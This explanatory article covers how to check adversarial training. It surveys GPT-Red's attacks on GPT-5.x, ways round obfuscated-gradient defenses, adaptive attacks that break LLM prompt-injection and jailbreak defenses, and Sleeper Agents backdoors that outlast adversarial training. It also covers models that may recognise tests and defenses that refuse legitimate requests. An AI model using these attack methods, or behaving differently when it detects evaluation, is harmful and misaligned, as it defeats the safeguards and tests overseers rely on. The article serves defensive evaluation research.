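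The results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI, which developed both models. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier red-teaming contest, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI ran this test on its own copy of the contest. Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test drafts of its attacks. When GPT-5.5 was the attacker, it did about as well as people without this ability and substantially better with it. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5 under the same conditions, which suggests that its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

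OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A direct injection is text in a user's message that tries to override the developer's instructions. The figure doesn't cover attacks hidden in outside material, such as web pages or emails. GPT-Red used that kind of attack in the contest scenarios, where its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

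According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI says that in a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but a failure rate just under 23% is still hundreds of times the 0.05% in the announcement. The article also reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a long conversation or use images, so training against it may do little to protect a model from those attacks.

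### Measuring what goes wrong

If an attacker keeps reusing one successful trick, training on its attacks fixes only that weakness. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's attacks often narrowed to a few similar strategies. Adding defenders that resisted different attacks forced it to look for each one's weaknesses. To check this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which showed that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders.

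Differences among the prompts in one batch are a less reliable sign of variety. In one ReverseGen experiment, the diversity of the proposer's prompts rose from 0.610 to 0.799 over three rounds, while its novelty score, which measures how many prompts differ from those in its training data, fell from 35.37 to 2.35. The prompts differed from each other, but nearly all were close to prompts in that data.

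Invalid failures inflate an attacker's success rate without revealing a real weakness. GPT-Red could cheat by altering parts of a task that a real attacker couldn't reach, or by replacing an image that the defender needs. The rules therefore limit which text it can edit, and a replacement image must preserve the facts needed for the original task. When the goal is to obtain harmful content, the checks reject requests to translate harmful content already in the prompt, because the answer would provide nothing new. The share of attacks that fail these checks shows how often the attacker cheats, and people need to read a sample of the accepted attacks to find cheating that the checks miss.

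Wrong labels are a separate problem, because even a clear prompt can have one. The best measure is how often people who haven't seen the original label agree with it. In Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of statements, but checkers confirmed real errors on only 9.52% of all statements, so nearly half of the apparent failures were doubtful. Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of the same size and found that confirmed failures were much more useful than unchecked examples. In the 20-round NLI study, the checks removed 37% of the statements written against the retrained model and 30% of the ordinary ones.

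A model can also become harder to attack by refusing too much. An assistant that ignored all its email would resist every attack hidden there but be useless. Rewarding defenders only for resisting attacks would encourage this, so GPT-Red's opponents also have to finish their tasks. Attack success rates don't measure excessive refusal. The three safety tests in the ReverseGen study, for example, contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

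Researchers can measure excessive refusal by the share of harmless requests a model refuses and by how often it completes tasks when there is no attack. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusal and general ability and found no loss of normal capabilities, but its announcement gives no figures. A strict test would include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a colleague's legitimate email asking the assistant's user to send a file.

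## Checking that the weakness is gone

When a model stops failing on an attacker's inputs after training on them, it may have lost the underlying weakness or learned only to defeat that attacker. Testing it against the same attacker can't distinguish the two. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections after training on GPT-Red's attacks. But according to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red had finished its own training before it produced those attacks, so the figure doesn't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would do.

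### Defenses that spoil the gradient

A defense can also pass a test by disabling the attack while the adversarial examples remain. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying an image. Pixel values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 100 to 105, well within the usual budget of 8, changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, so the classifier's input changes by 16.

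*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Some defenses, like the rounding program, leave the attacker with no gradient or a wrong one. Others alter the image at random, so the gradient from one attempt is a poor guide to the next. A third group uses such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can get around all three. To handle rounding, the attacker classifies the rounded image but computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Averaging the gradient over many random alterations deals with the randomness.

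"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table shows three of the seven, with their accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Defense | Originally reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
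| Coding pixel values in steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The partly defeated defense used a GAN to replace each image of a digit with the closest image its generator could produce, which was meant to remove the adversary's changes. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images.

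Ordinary adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defenses that held up, with 47% accuracy. The first defense in the table therefore did worse than adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so the network never learned to resist the images that a stronger attack finds.

That defense had also shown a warning sign. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

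- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

Engineers began to treat these signs as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defenses obfuscate gradients without showing these signs. The same underlying mistake has recurred in other fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had used only fixed attacks to test defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data, though these defenses changed the gradients. With simple adjustments, the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

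### Fitting the attack to the defense

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs after the defense is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. By 2020, nearly all new defenses for image classifiers had faced some attack of this kind, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defenses' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

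The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Most were close to plain gradient descent, with a loss function chosen so that a higher loss always meant a stronger attack. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing. If they are right, a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is useful for comparing similar models but weaker evidence that a defense with unusual components works.

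A stronger attack doesn't expose every flaw in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a safeguard that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. The attack, prompts and judge stayed the same, but the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on the text in one of its internal slots. Testers therefore also have to check that the defense receives only information it would have in real use.

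### Retesting language-model defenses

The largest recent re-evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), found the same problem in language models. It tested 12 published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and human testers to raise the rate above 90% for most of the defenses.

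Three of the 12 defenses involved training the model on attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test and 96% of those from an adapted search. The other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every time. Nasr and colleagues attribute such results to training on attacks collected in advance. They argue that only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

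Training with a minimax objective doesn't guarantee success either. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained this way, had reportedly missed almost no injections, but the new attacks got past it every time. They redefined the assigned task instead of openly contradicting it, and its training adversary probably hadn't produced attacks of that kind.

These success rates show that a determined attacker can break a defense, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computation and picked the method most likely to work against each defense. They also note that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks.

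Public competitions come closer to measuring the success rate of a single attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant harmful instructions in material that 13 models would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers planned repeated rounds because fixed tests become outdated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran again in April, June, July and August 2026.

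It is unclear whether people or programs make better testers. Human testers together broke every scenario in a subset of those that Nasr and colleagues studied, while automated search broke 69% of that subset. But in OpenAI's later test, GPT-Red did far better than people.

### Defended Go programs

Go is a favorable case for adversarial training because its rules limit what an attacker can do and the best programs play far better than people. Yet in 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary was weak enough to lose to amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe from capture.

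Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against this cyclic attack:

1. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games.
2. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary.
3. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness.

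They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Defended program | New adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
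| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The program from the nine rounds shows how misleading a test against old attackers can be. It beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, and usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest one. But the separately trained adversary, whose training used less than 5% as much computation as the program's, beat it in 81% of games at the lower search setting.

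Most of the new attacks exploited the original weakness. They changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person defending against them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the study, KataGo's developer argues that the particular variant an adversary finds doesn't matter much. But the "gift" attack was new. It led KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, and a rule then blocked the recapture.

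The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost always lost when the defended program searched 4,096 positions, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% to 27% when the program searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They tested no KataGo network newer than May 2024.

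### What a clean test still allows

Even against a single attacker, a test without failures leaves some risk. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

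If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.001% takes about 300,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

The limit applies only to the kinds of cases the attacker produces, and only if the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests are 10 attacks with 100 trivial variations each, they may be little more informative than 10 tests, for which the limit is 26%. A real attacker can also wait until the test is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses an attacker that observes a system's certification and can then switch tactics.

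A low failure rate can still allow many failures when an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9995ᵏ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that success rates vary widely between prompts. An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that the model always fails in 1 of 2,000 scenarios and never fails in the others. An attacker would then succeed on the first attempt in the weak scenario, but would not succeed in any other even after 1,000 attempts.

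Attackers can also focus on methods that have already worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested models on a selection of attacks from an earlier competition. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviors, depending on the model. With 10 queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

Developers can sometimes estimate very low failure rates without hundreds of thousands of tests. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure how safety training changed a model's token probabilities and use that change to make failures more common. They then extrapolate from the higher failure rates to estimate the original model's rate. With about 1,000 labeled responses and a scan of unlabeled ones that takes little compute, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in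 100,000 for versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and its estimates apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is not always true. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in its prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Adversarial training meant to remove the bad behavior instead taught the model to recognize its trigger more accurately.

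This can happen when an adversary finds prompts that set off the behavior by accident, perhaps because they resemble the trigger. Penalizing the model on those prompts teaches it to ignore similar prompts, but the real trigger never appears in training, so the model can still respond to it. Later tests without the trigger would then find no failures, however many the testers ran.

The main objection is that the researchers planted the behavior on purpose. Their experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove such behavior, but not that ordinary training would create it. However, they could detect the remaining behavior only because they knew its trigger, and a developer looking for unplanned behavior would not know the trigger.

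More recent studies look for a similar distinction in models without a planted trigger. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. The best probe for each of the six models scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' internal signals therefore carry some information about whether a prompt is a test.

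That doesn't show that the models act on the information. The probes may be detecting the format of test prompts, such as multiple-choice answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test, reacting to its format and changing safety-related behavior as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these the researchers measured. A model's own statements may not show how it will act either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* cites work by Knecht and colleagues showing that a model can say it is being tested without changing its physical actions.

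### A checklist

After adversarial training, a developer can check the result in six ways:

1. Use a new attacker. Train it against the finished model, or give human testers a full description of the defense. Count an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap, its accuracy under attack is 40%, although each attack alone suggests 70%.
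2. Try new kinds of input. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against small changes to words did not reliably protect models from inserted passages. Training on inserted passages did, but it usually helped less against changed words.
3. Measure ordinary accuracy, and compare it with the same model trained without an adversary. High ordinary accuracy is no evidence of robustness, since a network can keep it even when single-step adversarial training has collapsed.
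4. Count refusals of legitimate requests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations leave this out, and gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but blocks 40% of legitimate actions. If 10 of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would block about 4,000 legitimate requests to stop 9 or 10 attacks.
5. Allow repeated attempts. Report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries at each scenario, and list the scenarios that fail most often, because an average can hide them. If there were no failures, report the number of independent tests and the upper limit they support.
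6. Look inside the model where possible. If a probe easily separates the test prompts from ordinary ones, rewrite the tests to resemble ordinary use and see whether the model's behavior changes. A probe that finds no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may represent the difference in a way that a simple classifier can't detect.
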